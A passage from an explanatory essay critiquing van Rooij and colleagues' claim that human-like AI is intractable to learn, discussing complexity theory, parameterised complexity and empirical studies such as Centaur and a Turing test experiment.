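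Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program, P, behaves as people do. Suppose P is 1.6 billion bits long. The method is a procedure that contains a copy of P and prints it one bit at a time. This takes about 1.6 billion steps, or 1.6 seconds at a billion steps per second. The procedure draws no samples and succeeds every time.

Longer situations make no difference as long as one program P can handle them all. Computationalism suggests that one can, because the process that generates human behaviour does not change when someone hears a longer story. The same procedure then prints the same P for every n.

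Complexity theory counts the steps a procedure takes, not the work of discovering the procedure. If there is only one possible source, a procedure can have P built in, even though Dr. Ingenia has no copy of P and finding one is her whole difficulty. The theory therefore can't measure her difficulty in that case. It can when there are many possible sources and the learner must use the samples to work out which one it faces.

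A repaired theorem therefore needs an infinite class of human-like distributions, with situations of growing length. The class might contain one distribution for every possible person, or for every possible community and its language. The theorem would state that no fast learner succeeds on every distribution in the class. Whether that is true depends on what the class contains. If "I don't know" is acceptable often enough under every distribution, a learner that always gives that reply meets the better-than-chance criterion on all of them, and the theorem would be false for that class.

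### Describing human behaviour mathematically

Guerzhoy thinks a known hard problem could conceivably be reduced to the human version of AI-by-Learning, if that version really is NP-hard. The first obstacle he gives is that nobody can prove a mathematical statement about D without defining D mathematically. At best, one could perhaps check such a reduction empirically.

Some of the structure of D is easy to describe. If situations are natural photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and small features combine into larger ones. If behaviours are chess moves, they must be legal. Naming a move by its starting square and its target square gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 possibilities, of which only 20 are legal in the opening position. An engineer can rule out the other 4,012 without seeing any games. For this reason Guerzhoy also rejects the reply that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary.

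A list of such regularities would not be enough to prove hardness. The proof would need a method for turning any logical formula into a distribution within the human-like class, so that a fast learner for the class could be used to solve formulas. Researchers found such a method for Tetris, translating a known hard problem into sequences of blocks. They could do this because Tetris has a complete set of written rules that determine which sequences are possible and what a player can do with them. Human behaviour has no such set of rules, so one cannot yet say whether a distribution built from a formula belongs to the class.

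### People who carry out algorithms

Someone might point to a part of D instead of defining all of it. People can follow procedures, and some procedures produce outputs that are very hard to predict. If humans can execute any algorithm, then human behaviour includes samples from hard sources.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is small. They usually need pen and paper, so it matters whether the data include what they write down as they work.

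Hirahara's hidden keys provide a test of this. Someone who holds Ben's and Cleo's million-bit keys could recover the secret bit by hand. For each share bit, she would keep a running tally, odd or even, of the places where the key and the fresh string both have a 1. If the data contain only x and her final answer, a learner faces the original hard problem.

If the data also contain her notes, the problem becomes easy. Wherever the fresh string has a 1, her running tally changes if the key also has a 1 and stays the same if it has a 0, so the notes reveal that bit of the key. Each worked example reveals about half of the key's bits. After 30 examples, the probability that any of the million bits is still unknown is about 0.1 per cent. The notes also show that she uses only Ben's and Cleo's keys, and finding such a small group was the NP-hard part.

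Leaving the notes out makes the problem hard but, in Guerzhoy's view, unnatural. His extreme example is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which the sender uses once and then discards. Without the pad, every encrypted text is equally likely, so no program, however long it runs, can predict what a person will write with it. Guerzhoy says that anyone can make learning impossible by choosing a subset of the data for that purpose, and that anyone repairing the proof would have to show that the hard subset is interesting in itself. He allows that less extreme cases might be different, but says somebody would have to argue for that.

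Hash functions are a less extreme case. A hash function scrambles a text of any length into a short string, and nobody knows a feasible way to work backwards from the string. People can compute one by hand. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one round of the hash function SHA-256 with pencil and paper in 16 minutes and 45 seconds. The function has 64 rounds for each block of text, so a full block would take about 18 hours at that pace.

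Although this behaviour is hard to reverse, it is not hard to imitate, because the procedure is public and short. Guerzhoy suspects that existing Python code covers all the known examples of people carrying out algorithms of this complexity. If the training data include that code, he thinks the learning problem is very likely tractable. He acknowledges that no such code exists for human behaviour in general.

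If a person mixes a short secret key into each text before hashing it and records one bit of the result, the output behaves like a pseudorandom function, which no feasible learner can predict under standard cryptographic assumptions. A patient person could therefore produce behaviour that is hard to learn. Two features of this example limit how well it supports the paper's argument.

Other people cannot predict the bits either, so a program that fails at this task is no less human-like than they are.

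The criterion also averages over all situations. Suppose one situation in a million requires such a bit. A program that gets all of these wrong loses at most 0.0001 percentage points of its score, while the margin in the earlier example was 0.1 points. D as a whole would be hard only if hidden-key situations dominated it, and they plainly don't dominate human life. A person asked to spend 18 hours on arithmetic may also refuse, in which case B_s includes refusal and a program that refuses passes.

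### Allowing for inductive bias

A method with the right inductive bias may easily learn even a class of sources that looks hopeless for blind search. Guerzhoy cites the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learning method is better than another when any rule could be the true one. However, a good model exists for any particular computable rule.

The brightness learner is an extreme example. It assumes that only the sum of the pixels matters, which leaves a single number to learn. Convolutional neural networks make the weaker assumption that an edge or a corner looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, so they need far fewer weights than ordinary networks. In an ordinary network, a unit that takes a picture of 100 × 100 pixels as input has 10,000 weights. A convolutional unit may take a patch of only 3 × 3 pixels, and the network applies the same nine weights everywhere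 in the picture. Researchers believe that convolutional networks learn easily from natural photographs because the assumption is roughly true of such photographs.

Guerzhoy concedes that inductive bias is not directly an issue in the original proof. The theorem covers methods with every possible bias, since each fails on some source. Bias becomes an issue if someone restricts D to human-like sources, because a proof must then show that no bias suits them. He accepts that we may never find a good bias for AGI, but knows of no proof that finding one is mathematically impossible.

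Some sceptics about language models also appeal to inductive bias. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued in the *New York Times* in 2023 that a child acquires language quickly from very little data. Guerzhoy tentatively reads them as claiming that innate structure makes human language learnable for children, and that language models lack this structure. If so, the difficulty of learning a language depends on the learner, and an engineer could in principle build the same structure into a machine. Children also ask questions and get answers, which Dr. Ingenia cannot do, so their success is not a direct counterexample to a theorem about learning from random samples.

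Guerzhoy draws a comparison with Hume's problem of induction. Whether learning from past cases works is a contingent fact about the universe, and anyone who claims that it fails for some part of the universe needs evidence about that part. Human behaviour is one such part, so a proof that uses no facts about people cannot show that their behaviour is hard to learn from data.

### Samplability and open-endedness

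The hard sources in van Rooij and colleagues' proof all have a short, fast rule, and a fast program can generate their samples. This makes the theorem stronger than the word "arbitrary" suggests, because it does not rely on pure noise or lawless tables of answers. Only a tiny share of possible rules have short programs. For situations of 1,000 bits and behaviours of one bit, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, and programs of at most a million bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ of them. The theorem shows that learning can be infeasible even when the source is guaranteed to have a short, fast rule and samples that are fast to generate, which the no-free-lunch theorems do not show.

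Samplability also fits the authors' view of the mind. If human cognition is a tractable computation, and an equally tractable process generates the situations, then human behaviour is samplable and belongs to the class that the theorem covers. But that class includes sorting by brightness and ranges from very easy sources to very hard ones, so membership does not show how hard human behaviour is to learn.

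The authors also describe cognition as productive and Turing-complete. Productivity, the ability to produce infinitely many thoughts and sentences, is weak evidence of hardness. A program that puts "she said that" in front of whatever it reads can produce infinitely many sentences, and a learner could discover its rule from a few examples.

Turing-completeness looks like a more promising repair, because people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything that a computer can. So for each hard source in the proof, we can imagine a person who produces exactly the same pairs. Whether this makes the source hard to learn depends on where that person's instructions are.

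If the instructions are part of the situation, the program only has to follow them. One fixed-length interpreter can follow any set of instructions, as an ordinary computer does when it runs software, and an engineer can supply the interpreter without learning it from samples. If the instructions are not part of the situation, they work like a secret key, and other people couldn't predict the person's answers either.

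The sizes in Hirahara's construction are another problem. His proof needs 16-trillion-bit keys for a formula with 100 letters. A person using one of these keys and checking one place per second would take about 500,000 years to recover a single share bit. His sources also stop being hard once the size limit exceeds roughly the length of one situation, and Dr. Ingenia's limit is far above that.

Besides, Turing-completeness is about what people could do, while D records what they actually do. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but if its owner only uses it to add up bills, a record of its inputs and outputs is easy to learn from.

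One could still define the human-like class to include every possible person who follows a secret procedure, and let the procedure's length and running time grow polynomially with n. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner would succeed on that whole class. This would be a valid theorem about people in the authors' idealised sense. It would show that no feasible method can predict everyone who might be following a secret procedure. No human can do that either, so the theorem would not show a difference between machines that learn from data and the minds they are supposed to match.

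## Checking what NP-hardness implies at human scale

Even if someone repaired the theorem and proved that no fast learner succeeds on every human-like source, the result would describe how the difficulty of learning grows as situations get longer without limit. Real situations have limited length, and a forecast about AGI depends on how much computation learning takes at that length.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable in practice for "trivially simple situations (small n)". They claim that any attempt to scale up to situations of human complexity, with medium to large n, will necessarily consume an astronomical amount of time and samples. They illustrate this growth in Box 1 of their article, which they also cite to support their claim that the performance of AI systems cannot scale up.

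Later statements are stronger. Van Rooij and Guest write in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. A Radboud University news release quotes van Rooij as saying that nobody can ever train AI systems well enough to reach human-level cognition. The Dutch trade magazine Computable summarised the claim by writing that there will never be enough computing power.

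These forecasts follow from the amount of computation required only if learning human behaviour takes more steps than computers could complete in the time each forecast allows. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would complete about 1.6 × 10³⁵ steps in the five billion years or so that the sun has left. A million such computers would complete about 10³³ steps in 30 years, the figure used here for the few decades that the 2024 article mentions.

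### What a growth rate implies at one length

NP-hardness doesn't provide such a number. If NP is not contained in BPP, no polynomial limits the running time of a learner that succeeds on every source. Many functions outgrow every polynomial, and their values at any given n can differ greatly. Here are four of them for n = 900, the length of a text message of about 112 characters, and for n = 16,000, the length of a page.

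| Number of steps | At n = 900 | Time for n = 900 at a billion steps per second | At n = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 8.5 × 10²⁷⁰ | 3 × 10²⁵⁴ years | 3 × 10⁴⁸¹⁶ |
| n^(log₂ n) | about 10²⁹ | 3 trillion years | 5 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 2^√n | about 10⁹ | 1 second | 10³⁸ |
| 2^(n/100) | 512 | half a microsecond | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |

For comparison, the polynomial n¹⁰ is about 3.5 × 10²⁹ at n = 900, which is more than any of the last three.

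For page-length situations, all four functions exceed the budget of 10³³ steps. If learning human behaviour took 2^(n/100) steps, van Rooij and colleagues would be right about situations the length of a page, though wrong about those the length of a text message. But the theorem gives no reason to expect one of these four functions over others. The function 2^(n^(1/4)) also outgrows every polynomial, yet it is only about 2,400 at n = 16,000 and doesn't reach 10³³ until situations are about 144 million bits long.

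Growth could be this slow here because Hirahara's reduction turns short formulas into very long inputs. For a formula with 100 letters, his proof needs keys of 16 trillion bits. With ten share bits per letter, a single input has about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits, enough to fill about a trillion pages. A single page has room only for much smaller formulas, and a formula with ten letters has just 1,024 combinations to try. The reduction therefore provides no evidence that learning from page-long situations is slow. Even the stronger assumption mentioned earlier, the exponential time hypothesis, gives no figure, because it doesn't specify the constant in its exponent.

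Factoring large numbers is an example of this uncertainty. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers, and dividing an 829-bit number by every candidate up to its square root would take about 10¹²⁵ steps. Yet in 2020 researchers factored such a number, known as RSA-250, by using many machines to do work that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Numbers of 2,048 bits are still far out of reach. Factoring does become infeasible as numbers grow, but researchers had to study the best methods and run them to find out roughly at what size.

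### Counting situations and counting steps

The first row of the table is also the number of different situations that 900 bits can describe. A learner has to cope with all of them, which would require a comparable amount of work if each situation needed its own unrelated response, but not when situations share a pattern.

Suppose the correct output is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner doesn't know which of the 900 bits count. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible selections, so there are as many candidate rules as situations. But each random sample eliminates about half of the wrong rules that remain. After 910 samples, the probability that any wrong rule still fits is less than 1 in 1,000. Gaussian elimination then finds the right rule in about 900³ (730 million) steps, which takes less than a second at a billion steps per second. The learner then responds correctly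 in all 8.5 × 10²⁷⁰ situations, having seen 910 of them.

For programs in general, the number of samples depends mainly on the size limit K. The earlier calculation gave about 7,000 samples for a limit of 1,000 bits. For K = 1.6 billion bits, it gives about 11 billion. If each sample contains a page, the situations take up about 22 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

Van Rooij and colleagues list the number of samples among the resources that must become astronomical. The theorem doesn't support including samples, because it concerns only the computation needed to find a program.

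An ordinary error rate can also sound extreme when it is expressed as a number of situations. According to the paper, AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". A program that responds correctly in 99 per cent of all 900-bit situations is still wrong in about 8.5 × 10²⁶⁸ of them, and so is a person with the same error rate.

### Why cognitive scientists use asymptotic results

Complexity theory is still relevant to the study of minds. Van Rooij has argued this since long before the Ingenia Theorem, most fully in "The tractable cognition thesis" (2008). According to this thesis, people's cognitive capacities are limited to those that a mind with realistic resources can compute. A theory that attributes an intractable computation to the mind is therefore wrong in some way, even if it fits laboratory results.

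Suppose a theorist proposes that people decide what to believe by comparing every combination of beliefs and choosing the most coherent one. An experiment with five beliefs has 32 combinations, but 100 beliefs have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even a brain that could compare 10¹⁵ combinations per second would need about 40 million years to get through them. More speed would barely help, because each added belief doubles the number of combinations. Theorists can use asymptotic analysis to recognise when a model that works in the laboratory may fail outside it.

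Van Rooij answers the common objection that the brain works in parallel by arguing that parallel hardware divides the time only by a limited factor, which exponential growth eventually exceeds. A hundred billion processors, about one for each neuron, would allow for only about 37 more beliefs.

Others reply that people use heuristics, quick methods that usually work. In her view, this changes the theory rather than defending it. If people use a heuristic that often returns a less coherent combination, they do not compute the most coherent one, and the theory should describe what they do compute. Approximation doesn't automatically help either. In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij pointed out that some of the calculations in theories of the mind as a Bayesian reasoner are intractable even to approximate.

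A third objection is that the hard cases never arise in everyday life. Van Rooij answers that the theory should then specify which cases do arise, so that researchers can check whether the restricted problem is tractable. *Cognition and Intractability* (2019), a textbook by van Rooij, Mark Blokpoel, Kwisthout and Wareham, teaches how to do this. Van Rooij and Guest cite the book for the claim that nobody has yet given a tractable account of broad capacities such as reasoning, planning or communication.

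These answers are persuasive about theories of cognition, where a proof of intractability succeeds if it leads to a revised theory. But the 2024 forecast uses the intractability of a formal problem as evidence that engineers will fail, so an error in the formal problem would undermine the forecast rather than just lead to a better model.

Using a mind also leaves less time for computation than building one does. A person has to understand each sentence within a second or so, while engineers can spend months training a system and then use it for years. A computation may therefore be too slow for a theory of everyday thinking but still fast enough for finding a program.

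### How parameterised complexity locates the difficulty

Van Rooij also argued in the 2008 article that polynomial time is too strict a standard for cognition. Some NP-hard problems are easy whenever one feature of the input is small, no matter how long the rest is, so a theory based on such a problem might still be true. Van Rooij proposed replacing polynomial time with fixed-parameter tractability, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed in the 1990s.

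In the formula with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov, each bracket contains two people, and the task is to choose a small group that includes at least one person from every bracket. If there were 1,000 people and the group could have at most ten members, trying every group of ten would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups.

A better method starts with any bracket, say (Ana or Ben). The group must include Ana or Ben, so the method tries each in turn. In each case it removes the brackets that the chosen person satisfies, takes any remaining bracket and branches again. After ten choices the group is full, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. Adding another thousand people lengthens the formula but does not raise this limit, because the exponential part of the work depends only on the size of the group.

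A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where k is the chosen feature, called the parameter, c is a constant, and f can grow arbitrarily fast. For the problem with two people in each bracket, f(k) is 2ᵏ.

Choosing the right parameter takes some care. If brackets may contain three people, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches, which is manageable. If they may contain any number of people, each step can have as many branches as there are people in the longest bracket, and complexity theorists believe that a small group is not enough to guarantee a fast method. The difficulty then comes from large groups and long brackets together, and limiting both makes the problem tractable.

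Van Rooij, Wareham and three colleagues used this approach in 2008 to look for the source of intractability in Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy, which explains how people match the structure of one situation to that of another. They pointed out that the restrictions that make a model tractable are often not obvious. NP-hardness alone doesn't show which restrictions would work for analogy or for learning from human behaviour.

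### What such an analysis of AI-by-Learning would need

The analysis would first need candidate parameters, and the size limit K is an obvious one. If each situation has one acceptable behaviour and every program runs in polynomial time, the learner can try every program of at most K bits on a batch of samples, which takes about 2^(K+1) tests. AI-by-Learning is therefore fixed-parameter tractable for K in this case, but that only helps if K is tiny. A limit of 20 bits gives about two million programs to try, while a limit of 1.6 billion bits gives far too many for the method to work.

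Another candidate is the number of bits in the situation that affect the response. In a message of 900 bits, perhaps only a few matter. If three do, there are about 121 million possible sets of three, and a computer can check them all. If ten do, there are about 9 × 10²² sets. Checking every set isn't fixed-parameter tractable, because the number of sets grows roughly as nᵏ when k of the n bits matter. Vikraman Arvind, Johannes Köbler and Wolfgang Lindner showed in 2007 that finding a rule that uses only k bits is hard in the parameterised sense when the examples can come from any distribution. Limiting the number of relevant bits therefore probably doesn't make the problem tractable in the worst case, which counts in favour of van Rooij and colleagues.

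The limit on the length of the learner's program is a more promising parameter. Hirahara's hidden-key sources are hard to learn when this limit is close to the length of the shortest perfect program, and become easy once it slightly exceeds n. An analysis could determine how the running time changes with the ratio of the limit to the length of the shortest good program, as that ratio grows.

For each candidate parameter, a theorist would have to find a method whose running time has the required form or give evidence that none exists. Downey and Fellows developed a counterpart to NP-hardness for giving such evidence. Someone would then have to measure the parameter in human behaviour, because a method that is fast only for small values is useless if the values in human behaviour are large. That measurement needs data about people, which the 2024 proof does not use.

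As Neerlandistiek noted, the result makes no additional assumptions about the class of models. In a parameterised analysis, researchers add such assumptions one at a time and check which remove the hardness. Van Rooij and Wareham's earlier work therefore provides a way to test how widely the Ingenia Theorem applies.

### What would justify "astronomically unlikely"

A proof that no reliable method exists would undermine the claim that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues go further by calling a human-like system "astronomically unlikely" within a few decades, which assigns a very small probability to success.

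The size of the search space does not determine this probability, because good programs may be extremely rare among all possible programs without being hard to find. In the 900-bit example, picking a rule at random would succeed once in 8.5 × 10²⁷⁰ attempts, but Gaussian elimination finds the right rule almost every time.

The theorem requires the learner to succeed with probability δ(n). If every fast learner failed on human-like sources, each one's success rate would be negligible, but a negligible probability can still be fairly large at a given length n. The functions 1/2ⁿ, 1/2^√n and 1/2^(n/100) are all negligible. At n = 900, the first is astronomically small, the second is about one in a billion and the third is 1 in 512. An engineer with a 1 in 512 chance per attempt would probably succeed within a few hundred attempts.

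A concrete lower bound would be useful evidence. It would specify the length of the situations, the size limit and the required success rate, and show that every method needs more than, say, 10³³ steps. Complexity theorists are very far from proving anything like this for general computation. For circuits of two-input gates, the best lower bound anyone has proved for a specific function in NP is only slightly more than 3n gates for an n-bit input, or a few thousand gates when n is 900.

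Cryptographers face the same difficulty and rely on estimates instead. The best known general attack on AES-128, a standard encryption method, takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, and nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible. Confidence in AES-128 comes from decades of attempts by experts to break it at the key length people use. A comparable estimate for learning human behaviour would have to rest on the record of past attempts, not on NP-hardness.

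The other kind of evidence is hardness for typical instances, which varies greatly among NP-hard problems. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 a team led by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook found a tour through 85,900 locations on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one existed. Their software exploited the geometry of the problem.

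*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, applies this point to arguments about the limits of AI. Even if a problem is intractable in general, someone may still be able to handle a particular instance by exploiting a regularity, using a heuristic, accepting an approximate or probabilistic solution, or avoiding the problem altogether. The Ingenia Theorem accounts for approximate and probabilistic solutions, but not for the other options.

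To establish typical hardness, somebody would have to describe how human-like sources arise and show that fast learners fail on nearly all of them. Nobody has proved a result that combines both kinds of evidence. It might show that, for page-long situations, every method that takes fewer than 10³³ steps fails on all but a minute fraction of human-like sources. That would come close to justifying the words "astronomically unlikely", at least for engineers who rely on such samples.

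## Judging what the authors infer about existing AI and AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the Ingenia Theorem that every AI system built so far misses even the low bar, that the claim of inevitable AGI is a contradiction, that building a mind piece by piece cannot help, and that machine learning will produce neither human-like nor human-level AI. All four conclusions depend on the assumption that fast learning algorithms fail on human behaviour, which nobody has proved. They could still be true for other reasons, and tests of existing systems provide some evidence.

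### Whether every existing system misses the low bar

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that, because engineers have limited time, every existing AI comes either from a tractable procedure or from a longer one stopped early. Since no tractable procedure solves AI-by-Learning, they conclude that these systems must make many errors, that they "fail to meet the low standard" of the theorem, and that they do not capture human behaviour even approximately.

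This argument rests on a confusion between a procedure and the program it returns. A procedure solves AI-by-Learning only if it succeeds on every permitted source, so one that does not solve it may still return a good program for a particular source.

A procedure can fail to solve satisfiability in general and still work on many formulas. For example, making every variable true fails on (a or b or not-c) and (not-a or c) and (not-b or not-c), which has a solution. But it satisfies (Ana or Ben) and (Ben or Cleo) and (Cleo or Dov), along with every other formula that doesn't contain "not". A search stopped after an hour may also have found a good program, even if examining every candidate would take a billion years.

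A training method can therefore fail on Hirahara's hidden keys and still return a program that meets the criterion for human behaviour. The criterion is easy to meet. In the earlier example with 100-bit replies, a chatbot passes if its reply is one a person might give in just two out of every thousand situations it faces. A chatbot that always replied "I don't know" would probably do better than that, and it would be very surprising if current chatbots did worse.

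Van Rooij and colleagues expect readers to object that AI systems often seem human-like. They answer that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". On this view, no test result could count against their conclusion, because they can treat any failure as confirmation and dismiss any pass as the result of an easy test. Unfinished systems would also be expected to fail, so failures don't favour intractability over the simpler explanation that engineers need more time.

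The paper also says that its result fits the growing shortage of good training data. But the theorem holds even with unlimited perfect data, and a data shortage would be a problem even if learning were computationally easy.

### Tests of language comprehension

One of the rigorous tests that van Rooij and colleagues cite, in an early version, is *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023). Seven language models answered 40 questions about short texts, each several times, both in one word and at any length. One text states that Mary kissed Alice and Cleo, and that Cleo kissed Alice. The question is whether anyone kissed Mary, and the expected answer is no. The 400 people who took the same test answered about 90 per cent of the questions correctly and outperformed the models, whose errors also looked unlike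 human ones.

The study doesn't show whether the models beat chance in the paper's sense, because B_s includes people's mistakes. If some people answer "yes" to a question and others "no", neither answer counts as wrong. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, so the results don't show how a model would score on situations drawn from D. But the unusual errors are evidence that the models don't closely match human behaviour, at least for these seven models.

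A later study weakens even that evidence. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the same questions to 120 new participants. The half who could see the text while answering got 85.2 per cent right, and the half who saw the question only after the text had disappeared got 73.0 per cent. The earlier figure of 90 per cent included two trivial check questions, such as whether a red door is red, which the new study left out of its scores.

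People who could look back at the text still beat the models from the original study. Falcon and GPT-4, both from that study, beat people who couldn't look back, but that comparison is less convincing because a language model always has the whole text available. Two newer models, o1-mini and GPT-5, beat people in both conditions.

Rakshit and colleagues also asked 350 people to judge the 840 free-text answers from the original study. In 191 cases, at least 80 per cent of the judges accepted an answer that Dentella and colleagues had marked wrong. The opposite happened in 54 cases. One of the rejected answers was that the text didn't give enough information to determine whether Molly had hugged John, which is reasonable because the text doesn't mention it.

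The models' errors also partly resembled human ones. Forty per cent of the questions involve actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. Participants made more mistakes on these questions, probably because they assumed that whoever Mary kissed had kissed her back. Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models, also made more mistakes on them. This similarity is some evidence of close matching, though it concerns only one kind of mistake.

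In the same study, participants rated how grammatical seven difficult sentences were, and their average ratings conflicted with linguistic theory on six of them. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings, rising to 0.89 when the researchers told the model to answer as a linguist who studies how people use language. These figures also measure how closely the model matches people, but seven sentences are too few to establish much.

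GPT-5's high score on the comprehension questions is evidence that it performs well, but not that it answers as people do, because a program that matched the participants who could see the text would get about 15 per cent of the answers wrong. The score may also be inflated, because the questions had been public for some time before the researchers tested GPT-5 in December 2025. *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) warns that models often train on text that includes the tests researchers later give them.

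In the earlier *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) found that the models performed almost at chance on some judgements about language and tended to answer "yes". Here too, chance refers to the share of correct answers, so the near-chance accuracy doesn't bear on the 2024 paper's criterion. But a strong preference for "yes" that people don't share is evidence against close matching.

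Leivada (2025), a co-author of both studies by Dentella's group, concludes that intelligence and reasoning "cannot emerge as a side product of statistical inference". Like the claim that no existing AI can meet the low bar, this conclusion goes far beyond the evidence from a handful of tested models. The failure of a particular system doesn't prove that every system built in the same way must fail.

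Van Rooij and colleagues also cite work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Suppose a task requires ten correct digits in a row. A model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time completes the task in 11 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per digit, it succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts. The improvement is real, but steady progress on digits looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. This is a useful warning about how researchers measure progress, but it has no bearing on beating chance or on close matching.

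### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Psychology experiments are better suited to testing close matching, because researchers record what each participant chose in each situation. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

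They used these data to train Centaur, a modified version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor. They trained Centaur to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions. This is close to AI-by-Learning, with the important difference that Llama had already learned from a huge amount of other text.

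Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest, as well as on experiments that were not in Psych-101. Centaur assigns a probability to each possible choice, so the probability it gave to what people chose is a good measure of its accuracy. The table shows the geometric mean of these probabilities, converted from the average log-likelihoods in the article.

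| Test | Centaur | Llama without the added training | Specialised psychological model | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% | varies |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Three-option version of a familiar task | 66% | 54% | 38% | 33% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none | 20% if there are five answers |

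The test with a new story replaced the original's spaceships with magic carpets. The logic questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these questions did too, Centaur's probabilities were no better than random guessing, although the added training had improved them. This measure heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so Centaur may still have identified the most common human answer more often than chance.

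Even a perfect model would not reach 100 per cent in such a test, because people in the same situation make different choices. The gap between 64 and 100 per cent therefore comes from both Centaur's errors and human variation.

In these tests, Centaur's input included what the participant had done in earlier rounds. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur by itself in three experiments, where its own choices determined what happened next. This is harder than AI-by-Learning, in which a program's replies never affect later situations. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two slot machines. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78, a difference within the three-point limit the researchers had set for equivalence. Centaur also explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did.

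In another experiment, some people repeat whatever earned a reward last time, while others plan using what they know about the task. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two. This matters for close matching because a model could match the average person without resembling any individual.

Wulff, who co-wrote the Centaur article, and Mata report that Centaur can be brittle and sensitive to small changes in how a task is presented. In a short-term memory test by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. This result supports van Rooij and colleagues' warning that a system can match people on familiar tests and differ sharply on others. Their paper cites earlier work by Bowers as a model of critical testing.

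Centaur therefore seems to match people fairly closely in a limited range of experiments and to fail outside it. Its results don't directly test the better-than-chance criterion, because in many of these experiments people choose every available option at least occasionally, so every choice is acceptable. If a program must instead predict the choice a person actually made, Centaur clearly beats blind guessing in the tests with a new story and with three options. It learned to do so in days, from samples of human behaviour.

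### Passing as a person in conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) tested how human-like programs seem in open conversation. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With these instructions, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of rounds and Llama 3.1 405B in 56 per cent. Without them, they picked GPT-4.5 in 36 per cent. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, in 23 per cent.

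This study is relevant to whether a program can do better than chance. Almost every random string of characters is gibberish, and a judge would have immediately recognised a program that produced it. So for most of the conversation, GPT-4.5 must have given replies that a person might give, which is far more often than the criterion requires. The judges also chose what to write, so the program couldn't rely on situations in which a stock reply works.

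The evidence for close matching is weaker. If judges couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human half the time. A rate of 73 per cent means they noticed some difference and took the program's style as a sign of humanity. Five minutes of small talk also leave out most of what people do, and expert judges with more time might have asked questions that exposed the program.

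### Whether "inevitable" is a contradiction

Van Rooij and colleagues describe building human-like AI as searching for an object in a space of possibilities. They argue that anyone who claims this search is bound to succeed in practice must have a tractable procedure that provably finds the object if it exists. Since the Ingenia Theorem rules out such a procedure, they call the claim that engineers are on a fast track to inevitable AGI a "logical contradiction".

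Even on this strict reading, the two claims are compatible. The engineers would need a provable guarantee only for human behaviour, and the theorem allows guarantees for particular kinds of source, such as the one for sorting pictures by brightness.

Most forecasts don't need a provable guarantee. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no polynomial-time procedure can determine the winner from every position in chess generalised to boards of any size. Unlike the Ingenia Theorem, their result needs no unproven assumption. So no tractable procedure can provably find the best move in this general version of chess. Yet people in the early 1990s could reasonably expect a computer to beat the world champion soon, because chess programs had been improving for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

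Van Rooij and colleagues require people who believe AGI is inevitable to prove that they already have the right procedure, but people can have good reasons to expect a discovery before anyone makes it. For example, people predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion before Deep Blue existed.

Forecasts about AGI have less support than the chess forecast did. Chess has fixed rules and a rating scale that measures how far a program is from the champion, while researchers disagree about what AGI is and how to measure progress towards it.

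The authors are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. Showing that would require ruling out that progress stalls, that money or data run out, and that people decide to stop. Computationalism rules out none of these, because it implies only that a suitable program exists. Rising test scores don't rule them out either. But an outcome can be very likely without being inevitable, so refuting inevitability is not enough to show that AGI is unlikely.

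### Building a mind piece by piece

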